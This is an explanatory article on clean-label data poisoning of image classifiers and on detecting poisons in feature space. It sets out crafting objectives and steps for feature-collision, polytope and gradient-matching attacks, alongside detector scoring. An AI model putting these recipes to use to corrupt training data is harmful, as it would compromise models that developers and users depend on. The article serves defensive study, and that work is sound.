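# Detecting clean-label and feature-collision poisons in representation space

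## What is a clean-label poison, and where can a detector look for it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training examples. An image classifier, for instance, is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "ship", and developers train it on thousands of pictures that people have labelled. Anyone who can add altered pictures to that collection can change how the model behaves. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels, the inputs, or both. A dirty-label poison is an example that the attacker has mislabelled. A clean-label poison is an example that the attacker has altered slightly and that still carries the label a person would give it.

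An outsider can use clean-label poisons because they require no control over the labelling. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker could leave altered pictures on the web and wait for a bot to collect them. The attack can work even though whoever labels the pictures afterwards will label them correctly. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset, or 40,000 images in a dataset of 400 million, by buying expired domains that the dataset indexes.

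### Five ships and one frog

Most experiments on these attacks use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, divided equally among ten classes, so each class has 5,000 training images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on two of these classes, frog and ship.

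An attacker picks one photograph of a frog that will never appear in the training data. The attacker then slightly changes the pixels of five photographs of ships and leaves them labelled "ship". Someone else trains a classifier on a set that includes those five. If the attack succeeds, the classifier labels that one frog photograph "ship" and classifies nearly everything else as it would have without the attack.

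The frog photograph is the target, and its true class, frog, is the target class. Ship is the base class, the label that the poisons carry and that the attacker wants the model to output. The poison budget is the number or share of training examples the attacker may alter, here five out of 500. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128.

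Both budgets need checking when a paper reports a result. Zhu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 25.5. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) re-created several published attacks and found that some supposedly clean poisons were visibly damaged, including a cat that was unrecognisable. Its own benchmark sets ε at 8. A poison budget of 1% means five images in the frog experiment, 25 in one of the benchmark's tests and 500 in the CIFAR-10 tests of Han and colleagues. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success rates change with the size of the training set even at a fixed percentage, so using the same percentage does not make two experiments comparable.

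"Target class" can mean either the target's true class or the label the attacker wants it to receive. In work on backdoors, a related family of attacks described below, it usually means the label the attacker wants. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, use it that way, as does *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025). Usage also varies for the frog example. Zhu and colleagues call ship the target class, while De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, reuse the same two classes but call frog the target class and ship the base class. The second usage is clearer, and under it the "target class" of a backdoor paper is the base class.

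### What the attacker and the defender can do

The attacker may alter a few training images within ε and nothing else. The labels and the frog photograph are out of reach, and so is the training procedure. De Gaspari and colleagues write the attacker's task as one minimisation wrapped around another:

Choose the changes δ to minimise L(f(t; θ(δ)), b),

where θ(δ) is the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

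f is the model, θ is its internal weights, and L is the loss, which gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to a given label. The lower line is ordinary training on N images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, where a few of the images carry a change δᵢ no larger than ε. In the upper line, the attacker chooses those changes so that the trained model assigns the base label b to the target t. The attacker does not change the labels yᵢ, and the training sum does not include t. Solving this exactly would require retraining the model for every candidate change, so practical attacks take shortcuts, and what a detector can find depends on which shortcut the attack uses.

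Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. De Gaspari and colleagues assume full knowledge of the training data, the training procedure and the pretrained network that the victim builds on. Zhu and colleagues assume no access to the victim's model, so the attacker must craft poisons on substitute models and hope they also work on the victim's.

In the threat model of Han and colleagues, the defender has the training set but does not know the target, the base class, the number of poisons, ε or the attack method. The defender wants to stop the attack, keep the model about as accurate as one trained on clean data, and discard few images. The first aim conflicts with the others, since deleting most of the training set would stop almost any attack.

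### Why the label is no help and the position might be

Dirty-label poisons are fairly easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images by how badly their labels fitted. These images included 100 mislabelled poisons, and about 20 of them were among the 300 worst-fitting images. A random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

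A clean-label poison is correctly labelled, so a reviewer can't catch it by looking for labelling errors. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a hateful tweet labelled "no hate speech", which would make a reviewer suspicious, whereas a clean-label attacker starts with a harmless tweet. *HalluProbe* (2026) likewise describes data-cleaning methods that rely on inconsistent labels as less effective against clean-label poisoning. Professional annotators also miss most clean-label poisons in images, even when they inspect the pictures carefully.

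A detector can also look at the network's internal activity. A neural network passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. Shafahi and colleagues define feature space by the activations of the layer just before the output layer. In InceptionV3, one of the networks they attacked, that layer has 2,048 activations, so each picture becomes a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. The feature extractor is the network, or the part of it, that turns the picture into that point. The output layer then divides the space among the classes with flat boundaries. Pictures of the same class tend to lie close together.

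An attacker can get a frog onto the ship side of a classifier's decision boundary by altering some ship pictures until they lie next to the frog in feature space. Training then shifts the boundary to keep those ships on the ship side, and the frog ends up there too. This works because small changes to the pixels can move a picture a long way in feature space. But a detector can look for the resulting mismatch, since the label "ship" fits what a person sees in an altered picture but not where the picture lies in feature space. A test for this mismatch is called a label-consistency check.

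### When the position is informative

Whether a defender can count on such a mismatch depends first on the attacker's goal. The frog attack is triggerless, meaning the attacker never alters the target. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a response to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and later adds the patch to any picture they want the model to call a ship. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat this change at test time as the main difference between the two attacks. The triggerless poisons in the training set are all aimed at one frog that the defender has never seen, and many of them lie near it. The poisons of a clean-label backdoor are ships that share a trigger, or some preparation for one. They need not lie near the frogs or any other class besides their own, and they may resemble one another more than they resemble anything else.

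How the victim trains matters just as much. In transfer learning, the victim takes a feature extractor that someone else has trained, often freezes it, and trains only a new classifier on top. A frozen extractor gives every picture a fixed position in feature space before training begins, so the defender can compute the positions once. An attacker who knew the extractor was manipulating those same positions. When the victim trains from scratch, every layer starts with random weights, so there is no useful feature space until someone has trained a network, possibly on the poisons themselves. Positions can also move during training. When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers of a pretrained network adjust, a single poison that had been beside its target moved back to its own class.

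That drift is a problem for attackers too. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision, which moves each poison next to the target, succeeded in 22% of attempts against a frozen extractor that the attacker knew, but in only 1.33% when the victim trained from scratch. The success rate of Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons, fell from 85% to 2.33%. In transfer learning, it was only 8.5% when the attacker did not know the victim's extractor. The most successful attack on training from scratch, at 26%, was Witches' Brew, which works on the training gradients, used to update each weight, and does not require the poisons to lie near the target. So position is most informative in transfer learning, where the attacks that depend on it are also strongest.

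### Three signals

A defender can check whether an image's label disagrees with those of its neighbours in feature space. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) find the k training images nearest to each image and take the most common label among them. If a poisoned image labelled "ship" lies among frogs, the most common label is "frog", so the defender removes the image. Unpoisoned images can fail the same test. For example, a green boat photographed among reeds might lie closer to the frogs than to the other ships.

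A defender can measure each image's distance from its labelled class without comparing it with frogs. This involves averaging the positions of all images labelled "ship" to get a centroid, then removing the images farthest from it. This method can also remove unusual ships that aren't poisoned, and Peri and colleagues note that poisons can shift the centroid itself when a class is small. In the frog experiment the victim has 50 ship images, so five poisons make up a tenth of the average. De Gaspari and colleagues object that a poison's distance from its own class depends on ε and the method of attack, whereas it must approach the target class for the attack to work. They therefore argue for measuring closeness to the frogs, and for doing so at several depths of the network, because some attacks leave little trace in the last layer.

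Poisons may also form a separate cluster inside the class whose label they carry. Activation clustering, which Han and colleagues include in their comparisons, splits the images of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned. This suits attacks with many similar poisons. In Han and colleagues' backdoor tests, the attacker alters 500 of the 5,000 images in one class, which could plausibly form a visible group. The method is much less promising for five ship images arranged around a target frog image, and Peri and colleagues warn that poisons surrounding a target do not always form an identifiable cluster.

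### How to score a detector

Suppose an attacker has altered 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. A detector flags 1,000 images and the defender deletes them. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged and deleted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Clean images | 600 | 48,900 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

Recall is the share of all poisons that the detector flags, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. The 600 clean images it flags are false positives. The false-positive rate is usually the share of all clean images that are flagged, here 1.2%. Han and colleagues use the same name for the share of deleted images that are clean, here 60%. Equally good detectors could therefore have reported false-positive rates of 1.2% in one paper and 60% in another.

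The other two measures describe the model that the victim trains on the remaining images. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate means something different for each kind of attack. In a triggerless attack, it is the share of attempts in which the model gives the target the base label. Each attempt normally requires crafting a new set of poisons and training the model again. Han and colleagues ran 20 attempts per setting, so each attempt accounts for five percentage points of the rate.

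For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model gives the attacker's label. Turner and colleagues leave out images that already belonged to that class, but the formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, includes them. On CIFAR-10, that formula would give an accurate model that ignored the trigger a success rate of around 10%, because the model would correctly label the images already in the target class.

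Judging a defence also requires knowing how often the attack succeeds without it. Peri and colleagues and De Gaspari and colleagues test defences only on poisons that succeed when there is no defence, so the undefended success rate is 100% by construction. Han and colleagues count every attempt, and their undefended feature-collision attacks succeed only 15% to 35% of the time. A success rate of 10% after filtering is a much larger improvement from 100% than from 15% to 35%.

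Recall also doesn't always predict whether an attack will succeed. An effective poison is one the attack needs to succeed, and De Gaspari and colleagues found that a considerable share of feature-collision poisons do no harm when left in. The 100 surviving poisons in the table might therefore be harmless, or they might be more than enough for the attack to succeed.

A fair comparison of defenses also needs the number of training images each one deletes, alongside attack success rate and clean accuracy. Against one gradient-based attack, Han and colleagues' own detector and an older method, EPIC, both reduced the success rate to 5%. Their detector deleted about 900 training images on average, while EPIC deleted about 20,000, two fifths of the dataset. Clean accuracy differed by only two percentage points, at 89.9% for their detector and 87.9% for EPIC.

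## How does a feature-collision poison work?

A feature-collision poison looks like the base class to a person, but its position in feature space is almost the same as the target's. To make one, Shafahi and colleagues start from an ordinary picture b of the base class, such as a ship, and search for the picture p that minimises a sum of two squared distances:

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

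Here f(x) is the position of picture x in feature space, given by the network's activations, and t is the target, such as a frog. The left-hand term is small when x is close to the frog in feature space. The right-hand term compares x with the original ship pixel by pixel, and it is small when x still looks like that ship. The number β sets the weight of the right-hand term relative to the left. A large β keeps the ship looking clean but may stop it from getting close to the frog in feature space, while a small β lets it get close but may leave the picture looking damaged.

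Because this formula does not include the victim's training, the attacker needs only one fixed network and two pictures, and does not have to retrain a model for every candidate change.

The search begins at x₀ = b and repeats two steps:

Forward: x̂ᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ − λ∇‖f(xᵢ₋₁) − f(t)‖²

Backward: xᵢ = (x̂ᵢ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

The forward step changes the pixels in the direction that brings the picture closer to the frog in feature space, with λ setting the size of the step. The backward step mixes some of the original ship back in. If λβ is 0.25, the new picture is four fifths x̂ᵢ and one fifth original ship, so a pixel that started at 120 and that the forward step moved to 130 moves back to 128. An attacker with a perturbation budget can drop the penalty and clip every pixel to within ε of the original after each step.

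Shafahi and colleagues stopped the search when the poison was less than 3 units from the target, a threshold they based on the smallest distance between any two training images. A defender looking for near-duplicates still wouldn't find the poison, because the target is not in the training set.

Poisons can also be made to collide with inputs the attacker has modified, including audio. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on speech classifiers in which the attacker adds a trigger to recordings from one class, then alters correctly labelled recordings from another class until their features match those of the triggered recordings. The poisons don't contain the trigger, but the model learns to give their label to recordings that do.

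### Why the target follows the poison

Suppose the victim freezes the feature extractor and trains a two-class linear classifier on top of it. The classifier gives each point z in feature space a score s(z) = w·z + c and predicts "ship" when the score is positive. Its boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero, and a point's distance from it is |s(z)| / ‖w‖.

Without the poison in the training set, the boundary would leave both the frog and the poison on the frog side, since they are in nearly the same place. But the poison's label is "ship", so training changes w and c until s(f(p)) is positive. The frog's score can differ from the poison's only by as much as the gap between them allows:

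s(f(t)) = s(f(p)) + w·(f(t) − f(p)) ≥ s(f(p)) − ‖w‖ ‖f(t) − f(p)‖

Whenever the frog is closer to the poison than the poison is to the boundary, the right-hand side is positive, so the classifier must label the frog a ship.

The attack can fail in two ways. The victim's classifier may never fit the poison's label, or its decision boundary may pass between the poison and the target frog. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the second case with an example in which two poisons are closer to the target than any other training point, but the best linear classifier still gets the target right.

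Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. They froze every layer of InceptionV3 except the last, and trained that layer on 900 pictures of each class plus a single poison. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each of which targeted a different test picture. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while accuracy on other test pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. They also compared the weight vectors of classifiers trained with and without the poison, and found that the poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data.

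That is a very large effect for one picture in 1,801, and the setting favoured the attack. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training examples, so it could fit almost any labelling, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning. But the surplus of weights can't be the whole explanation, because when they added 900 cats, the training images outnumbered the features and the attack still worked on all 100 targets they tried.

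Success rates are much lower in later tests on CIFAR-10, even when the attacker knows the extractor. With no defence and 500 poisons per attack, Han and colleagues measured rates from 15% at ε = 8 to 35% at ε = 22. The dog-and-fish attack kept its 100% success rate with changes of no more than 2 per pixel. Picture size probably explains part of the difference, since small changes to many pixels can add up to a large movement in feature space and a CIFAR-10 picture has only 32 by 32 pixels.

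The success of feature collision also depends on the target, so an average success rate over random targets is a poor guide to the result for any particular one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained 100 clean models and recorded their confidence in each test image's correct label, averaged over the whole of training. They then attacked the images with the highest and lowest averages, using only images that every model classified correctly by the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the low-confidence images and 1.2% of the high-confidence ones.

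### What changes when every layer trains

The argument about the boundary depends on the poison staying where the attacker put it in representation space. If training updates all the layers, the poison can move back to its own class, as one did in the test by Shafahi and colleagues.

Shafahi and colleagues tested a poisoned frog image meant to make a network misclassify an airplane image as a frog. They added it to the training data of a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, then trained all the layers for ten more epochs, or passes through the data. The airplane's features stayed close to those of other airplanes, the decision boundary hardly moved, and the attack failed.

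The collision depends on a weakness in the early layers, which turn a faint pattern of pixel changes into airplane-like activations. If those layers are frozen, training can fit the label "frog" only by moving the boundary, but if they can change, it can remove the weakness instead. This resembles adversarial training, a defence in which developers train on altered pictures with correct labels so that the model stops responding to the alterations.

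To keep the poison and the target together, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base picture before starting the search:

b ← 0.3t + 0.7b

*Poison Frogs!* adds a watermark to each poison by blending in the target image at 30% opacity. The poisons then share real image content with the target, which is harder to train away than a weakness in the early layers. The attack also uses many poisons, each made from a different base picture. With about 50 poisons, it made the model label a bird "dog" in roughly 60% of trials. Against airplanes, with frogs as the base class, it succeeded on 53% of random targets and on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence. In a test on one airplane, the attack failed when the poisons had no watermark, all came from a single base picture, or were made without the feature-space search.

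The watermark makes it harder to call the poison clean-label, because blending in the target can visibly change the base picture. If a pixel is 100 in the base and 200 in the target, a 30% overlay moves it to 130 before the search begins. Shafahi and colleagues found that a 30% overlay was often hard to see in CIFAR-10 pictures but a 50% overlay was noticeable. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) describes the watermark as critical to the attack's success in this setting.

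Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the 50-poison attack with random pairs of classes and got a success rate of 92%, compared with the original 60%. They trained the victim model for 20 epochs instead of ten, which may explain some of the difference. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| Change to the set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Pretraining with random crops and flips, normalised data and a more common optimiser | 51% |
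| Pretraining on a different dataset, CIFAR-100 | 16% |
| Limiting pixel changes to ε = 8 | 7% |
| Flipping the target picture left to right | 7% |
| Using ResNet-18, a more modern network | 4% |
| Crafting the poisons on one type of network and attacking another | 4% |

The attack works against a fully trainable network, but only under narrow conditions. Several of these changes bring the set-up closer to ordinary practice.

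When the extractor is frozen, the boundary rotates to include the target in the base class. In the successful watermarked attacks, where all the layers train, the boundary rotates by only a fraction of a degree, and the target moves across it into the base class along with the poisons. A defender who examines the trained network then finds the poisons among pictures of their own class, with labels that fit, and doesn't have the target, which is the only picture out of place.

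In a clean network, one that has never trained on the poisons, the poison images lie next to the target and their labels look wrong. This trace can be absent from a network that has trained on them, so defenders should compute positions with a clean network if they have one. Even a clean network may not show the collision if its weights differ from those of the extractor the attacker targeted.

A defence that changes training can also change where the poisons end up in feature space. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) plots poisons and their target there. In an undefended model, the poisons overlap the target but keep the base label, and the model gives the target that label too. In a model trained with the paper's defence, the poisons move into the target class instead.

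### Surrounding the target

To collide with the target, each poison has to match hundreds or thousands of the target's activations at once. This is harder if the attacker doesn't know the victim's network and tries to produce a collision in several substitutes. Zhu and colleagues found that the search then tends to add parts of the target to the poison image. When they tried to make pictures of hooks collide with a fish, one hook picture acquired a fish's tail and another acquired almost a whole fish. Even a poison that collides with the target in every substitute may not collide with it in the victim's network.

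Their alternative, Convex Polytope, puts several poisons around the target and does not require any of them to be close to it. A two-dimensional example shows why this can work. Put the target t at (0, 0) and three poisons at

p₁ = (3, 0), p₂ = (−1.5, 2.6), p₃ = (−1.5, −2.6).

Each poison is 3 units from the target and about 5.2 units from the other two, and the average of the three positions is the target's position. Now take any linear classifier s(z) = w·z + c that gives all three poisons a positive score, meaning "ship". Because s is linear, its value at the average is the average of its values:

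s(t) = (s(p₁) + s(p₂) + s(p₃)) / 3 > 0

If a straight boundary puts all three poisons on the ship side, the target must be on that side too, although no poison is a near-copy of it. A single poison at the same distance would not guarantee this. With only p₁ in the training set, a boundary halfway between p₁ and the target would classify both correctly, but it would put p₂ and p₃ on the frog side.

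The argument works for any weights, equal or not, that are zero or more and add up to one. A weighted average of this kind is a convex combination. The convex combinations of the poisons fill the shape whose corners are the poisons, which is a triangle here and a convex polytope in general. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the ship score and the score of each other class.

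Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse. If the target is outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels every poison "ship" and the target something else. The boundary of one such classifier crosses the shortest line between the target and the polytope at right angles. The attack is therefore guaranteed to succeed against every linear classifier that fits the poisons if and only if the polytope encloses the target.

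Defenders can also apply the averaging argument to a clean classifier, which correctly gives the frog a negative score. The poisons' scores must average to that same negative number, so at least one poison must look at least as much like a frog to the classifier as the target does. The others may look like ships. For example, if the clean classifier's score is the horizontal coordinate minus 1, the target scores −1, p₂ and p₃ score −2.5 each, and p₁ scores +2. A label-consistency check based on this classifier would flag p₂ and p₃ and pass p₁. The argument holds only in a network where the polytope encloses the target.

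### From Convex Polytope to Bullseye Polytope

Real poisons have to stay close to their base pictures, so the attacker usually can't enclose the target exactly and tries to get as near as possible. With k poisons and m substitute networks f₁ to fₘ, Convex Polytope minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

over the poisons pⱼ and the weights cᵢⱼ. The weights must be zero or more and add up to one in each network, and no pixel may change by more than ε. Each term measures how far the target is from a weighted average of the poisons in one network. Dividing by ‖fᵢ(t)‖² stops networks with large activations from dominating the sum. The algorithm finds the best weights for the current poisons, takes one step to improve the poisons, clips their pixels to the budget and repeats.

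Zhu and colleagues tested this with the earlier example's setup of five ships and one frog, repeating the attack for 50 different frogs and using 18 substitute networks. With frozen extractors, feature collision succeeded at most half the time against each of the eight victim networks, while Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more against most of them. When the victims trained every layer, surrounding the target in the last layer alone almost never worked. Surrounding it in several layers raised the success rate above 60% against victims that shared an architecture with the substitutes, but GoogLeNet, an architecture the substitutes didn't include, remained very hard to attack.

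Convex Polytope's advantage over collision is less certain than these results suggest. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that the original comparison allowed the two attacks different amounts of pixel change. They ran both under the same limit, using substitute networks to attack victims the attacker had not seen. The training set had 2,500 images. With 50 poisons, the two attacks did about equally well, with Convex Polytope succeeding 22% of the time and collision 19.5%. With 250 poisons, enough to replace every picture in the base class, collision succeeded 69% of the time and Convex Polytope 37%.

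Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, identified a weakness in the objective itself. Once the target is just inside the polytope, the loss is zero and the search has no reason to continue. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a slight difference in the victim's feature space can put it outside. Their attack fixes every weight at 1/k, so that the search pulls the average of the poisons onto the target:

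minimise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

The triangle has a loss of zero under Bullseye Polytope, which lets the poisons stay far from the target as long as their displacements cancel out. Making several poisons collide with the target is a different attack, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as Convex Polytope with equal weights. It adds up each poison's squared distance from the target, which for the triangle gives 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 before any scaling.

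Fixing the weights also saves time, because searching for them took about 15 of the 17 hours Convex Polytope needed to make five poisons. Bullseye Polytope took 47 minutes for the same number of steps. When the victim trained all its layers, Bullseye Polytope's average success rate was 18 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, and 27 points higher in a version that averages over several randomised copies of each substitute network. Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights to check that the improvement came from centring and not just from fixing the weights. The attack generally worked better when the weights were closer to equal.

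When the attacker knows the frozen extractor, Bullseye Polytope is much stronger than collision. Han and colleagues measured success rates of 95% to 100% for it in the same CIFAR-10 tests. Xu and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 49.8% of target images that clean models had classified confidently throughout training, compared with 94.7% of those the models had been unsure about.

All these attacks target one exact picture, which limits an attacker who wants to disguise a physical object. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, flipping the target left to right cut Convex Polytope's success rate from 88% to 40%. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore tried centring the poisons on the average position of several photographs of the same car. With five photographs from different angles, the attack succeeded on about half of the unused views, over 16 percentage points more than with one photograph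 and the same number of poisons.

The guarantee also requires the victim's classifier to label every poison as the base class, and this condition often fails in practice. In Aghakhani and colleagues' tests with five poisons, the victims labeled only 84% of the poisons as the base class, and the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time. The attack failed mainly because the victim's training set contained genuine frogs very close to the target. These kept the target in its own class and often led the classifier to put some of the poisons there too.

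Raising the perturbation budget ε from about 2.5 to 7.7 increased the success rate from 4.5% to 33%, but raising it from 13 to 77 added only three percentage points. Adding poisons helped more, increasing success from 28% with three poisons to 57.75% with ten, apparently because the poisons near the target were then more likely to outnumber the frog images there. This local balance also determines whether a nearest-neighbour check such as Deep k-NN can catch the poisons.

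## How does gradient matching poison a model without a collision?

Feature collision and the polytope attacks depend on a stable feature space, but the feature space changes when the victim trains from scratch. Gradient matching targets the training updates instead. The attacker alters some ship pictures so that training on them, correctly labeled, changes the network's weights in roughly the way that training on the frog labeled "ship" would.

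### The two-level problem

The attacker's task is a bilevel problem, meaning that one minimisation is nested inside another. The attacker chooses the pixel changes δ to minimise A(θ(δ)), where θ(δ) is the model parameters θ that training finds by minimising T(θ, δ). A is the adversarial loss, which is small when the model labels the frog "ship", and T is the ordinary training loss on the poisoned training set.

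To improve a poison, the attacker needs to know how changing one of its pixels would change the frog's loss at the end of training. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

dA/dδ = ∇A(θ) · dθ/dδ

The first factor is the gradient of the adversarial loss, a list of how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. Any deep-learning library can compute it. The second factor is how the finished weights respond to the pixel. It is hard to compute because the pixel affects every update that uses its picture, and each update changes the starting point of the next.

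For logistic regression, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) turns the two-level problem into a single-level one by replacing the inner problem with the equations that hold at its minimum. This works because the loss is convex, so any weights with a gradient of zero minimise it. But a deep network has many sets of weights where the gradient is zero, and the one that training approaches depends on the initial weights and the order of the images, neither of which the attacker knows.

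*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) addresses the second factor. Its method runs a shortened training process in reverse, which avoids storing all the intermediate weights. According to Huang and colleagues, the method could poison simple models but not deep networks.

Exact gradients can now be computed through entire training runs, so the usual claim in poisoning papers that the exact problem is intractable for deep networks is no longer quite right. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, computed these gradients by saving a few checkpoints and replaying the steps between them. With ordinary training, the gradients were often infinite and generally useless, so the researchers also had to modify the network and its training until the result varied smoothly with the data. They then altered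 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and reduced test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same poisons reduced the accuracy of a normally trained model from 92.8% to 82.6%. However, this attack aimed to damage overall accuracy and could set pixels to any valid value. The paper did not test the method on a single target with a small ε.

### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison, the attack of Huang and colleagues, replaces the full training run with two updates. Starting from a partly trained network with weights θ₀, the attacker computes

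θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇T(θ₀, δ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇T(θ₁, δ)

and then changes δ to reduce A(θ₂). The learning rate α sets the size of each update. Differentiating through two updates is affordable, but it shows only how the poisons affect one network at one moment. Poisons made with a single substitute network did not work on new ones. The attack therefore averages the adversarial loss over 24 networks at different stages of training. It trains each of them a little further after every change to the poisons, and restarts each from new random weights when it reaches the last stage.

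MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. With a 1% poison budget on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Poisons made by feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. MetaPoison could shift colours slightly in addition to changing pixels by up to 8, so its ε understates how much the pictures could change.

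Huang and colleagues also plotted where the poisons lay in feature space. In one attack on a pretrained network, five poisons made the network mislabel the target without overlapping it or lying among pictures of its class. In an attack on a network trained from scratch, 50 poisons clustered with the target class in the earlier layers and joined their own class only in the last one. These plots of individual successful attacks don't establish how common either pattern is, but they show that an attack can work without leaving the mismatch that a label-consistency check detects in the last layer.

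### Imitating the frog's gradient

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) removed the look-ahead. An attacker with no restrictions would add the frog to the training set with the label "ship", and training on that example would push the weights towards mislabelling the frog. A clean-label attacker can't add it, but can look for altered ships that push the weights in the same direction.

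Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss on the frog with the label "ship", and gᵢ the gradient of the loss on poison i with its own label, which is also "ship". Both cover the weights in every layer. The attack minimises

B = 1 − (gₜ · Σᵢgᵢ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖Σᵢgᵢ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the frog's gradient and the sum of the poisons' gradients. It is −1 when the two are opposed, 0 when they are at right angles, and 1 when they point the same way, which makes B zero.

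Suppose the network has only two weights and the frog's gradient is (1, 0). One poison has the gradient (1, 1) and another has (1, −1). Each is 45 degrees away from the frog's gradient, with a cosine of about 0.71, but their sum is (2, 0), which points in the same direction as the frog's, so B is zero. The sideways parts cancel, much as the poisons' displacements do in Bullseye Polytope. Individual poisons can match far less well. For example, the gradients (−1, 3) and (2, −3) add up to (1, 0), although the first points partly away from the frog's. No single poison has to resemble the target in its gradient or its position.

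To craft the poisons, the attacker trains or downloads one network trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed. The attacker then picks some images from the base class, gives each a random perturbation within ε, and adjusts the pixels 250 times to reduce B, clipping the perturbations to ε each time. The attacker runs this search eight times from different random perturbations and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest B. Each adjustment uses only the poisons and the target, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training set.

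The attacker also has to allow for data augmentation, the random shifts, crops and flips that developers commonly apply to images during training. The attack succeeded every time when neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim alone used it. When the attacker also applied these random changes while crafting the poisons, the success rate rose to 91.25%.

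### How this relates to a collision

The gradient for the output layer has a simple form, which shows why collisions work in transfer learning and usually fail elsewhere. For a picture x it is

(q − y) f(x)ᵀ

where f(x) is the picture's position in feature space, q lists the probabilities the network gives to each class, and y has a 1 for the picture's label and 0 for the other classes. If a poison collides with the frog, the two have the same f(x) and the same q. Both carry the label "ship" in the attacker's calculation, so their output-layer gradients are identical.

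A collision produces a perfect gradient match when the victim trains only the output layer, because that layer's gradient is then the entire gradient. When the victim trains every layer, the output layer accounts for a small part of the gradient, and the collision does not make the rest match. Gradient matching covers all the layers, but the match is only approximate because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, each of which can change by at most ε, while a ResNet-18 has millions of weights.

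Attackers with more freedom to alter the training points can do much more damage with gradients. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) reconstructed training points from malicious gradients and reduced networks to random guessing with as few as 1% of the points poisoned. This was a worst-case attack on overall performance rather than on one target.

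The same formula explains a weakness of the cosine objective. A clean network already labels most ships correctly, so q is close to y and the gradient is small, whereas q − y is large for the frog labelled "ship". The cosine does not account for this difference in size. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, argue that poisons with small gradients may not outweigh the clean images. They multiplied the cosine objective by the squared distance between the gradients, which raised the success rate on a standard ResNet-18 benchmark from 45% to 52%. Using the squared distance alone gave only 19%. Geiping and colleagues had also found the cosine better than distance alone, by 91.25% to 61.25%, except on very narrow networks. Matching direction seems to matter most, and matching size also seems to help.

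The two-poison example is simpler than real training, because the sideways parts cancel only if both poisons contribute. Geiping and colleagues trained their victim models on batches of 128 pictures, so with a 1% budget a batch contains 1.3 poisons on average. Any cancellation therefore has to happen over many updates, while the weights keep changing.

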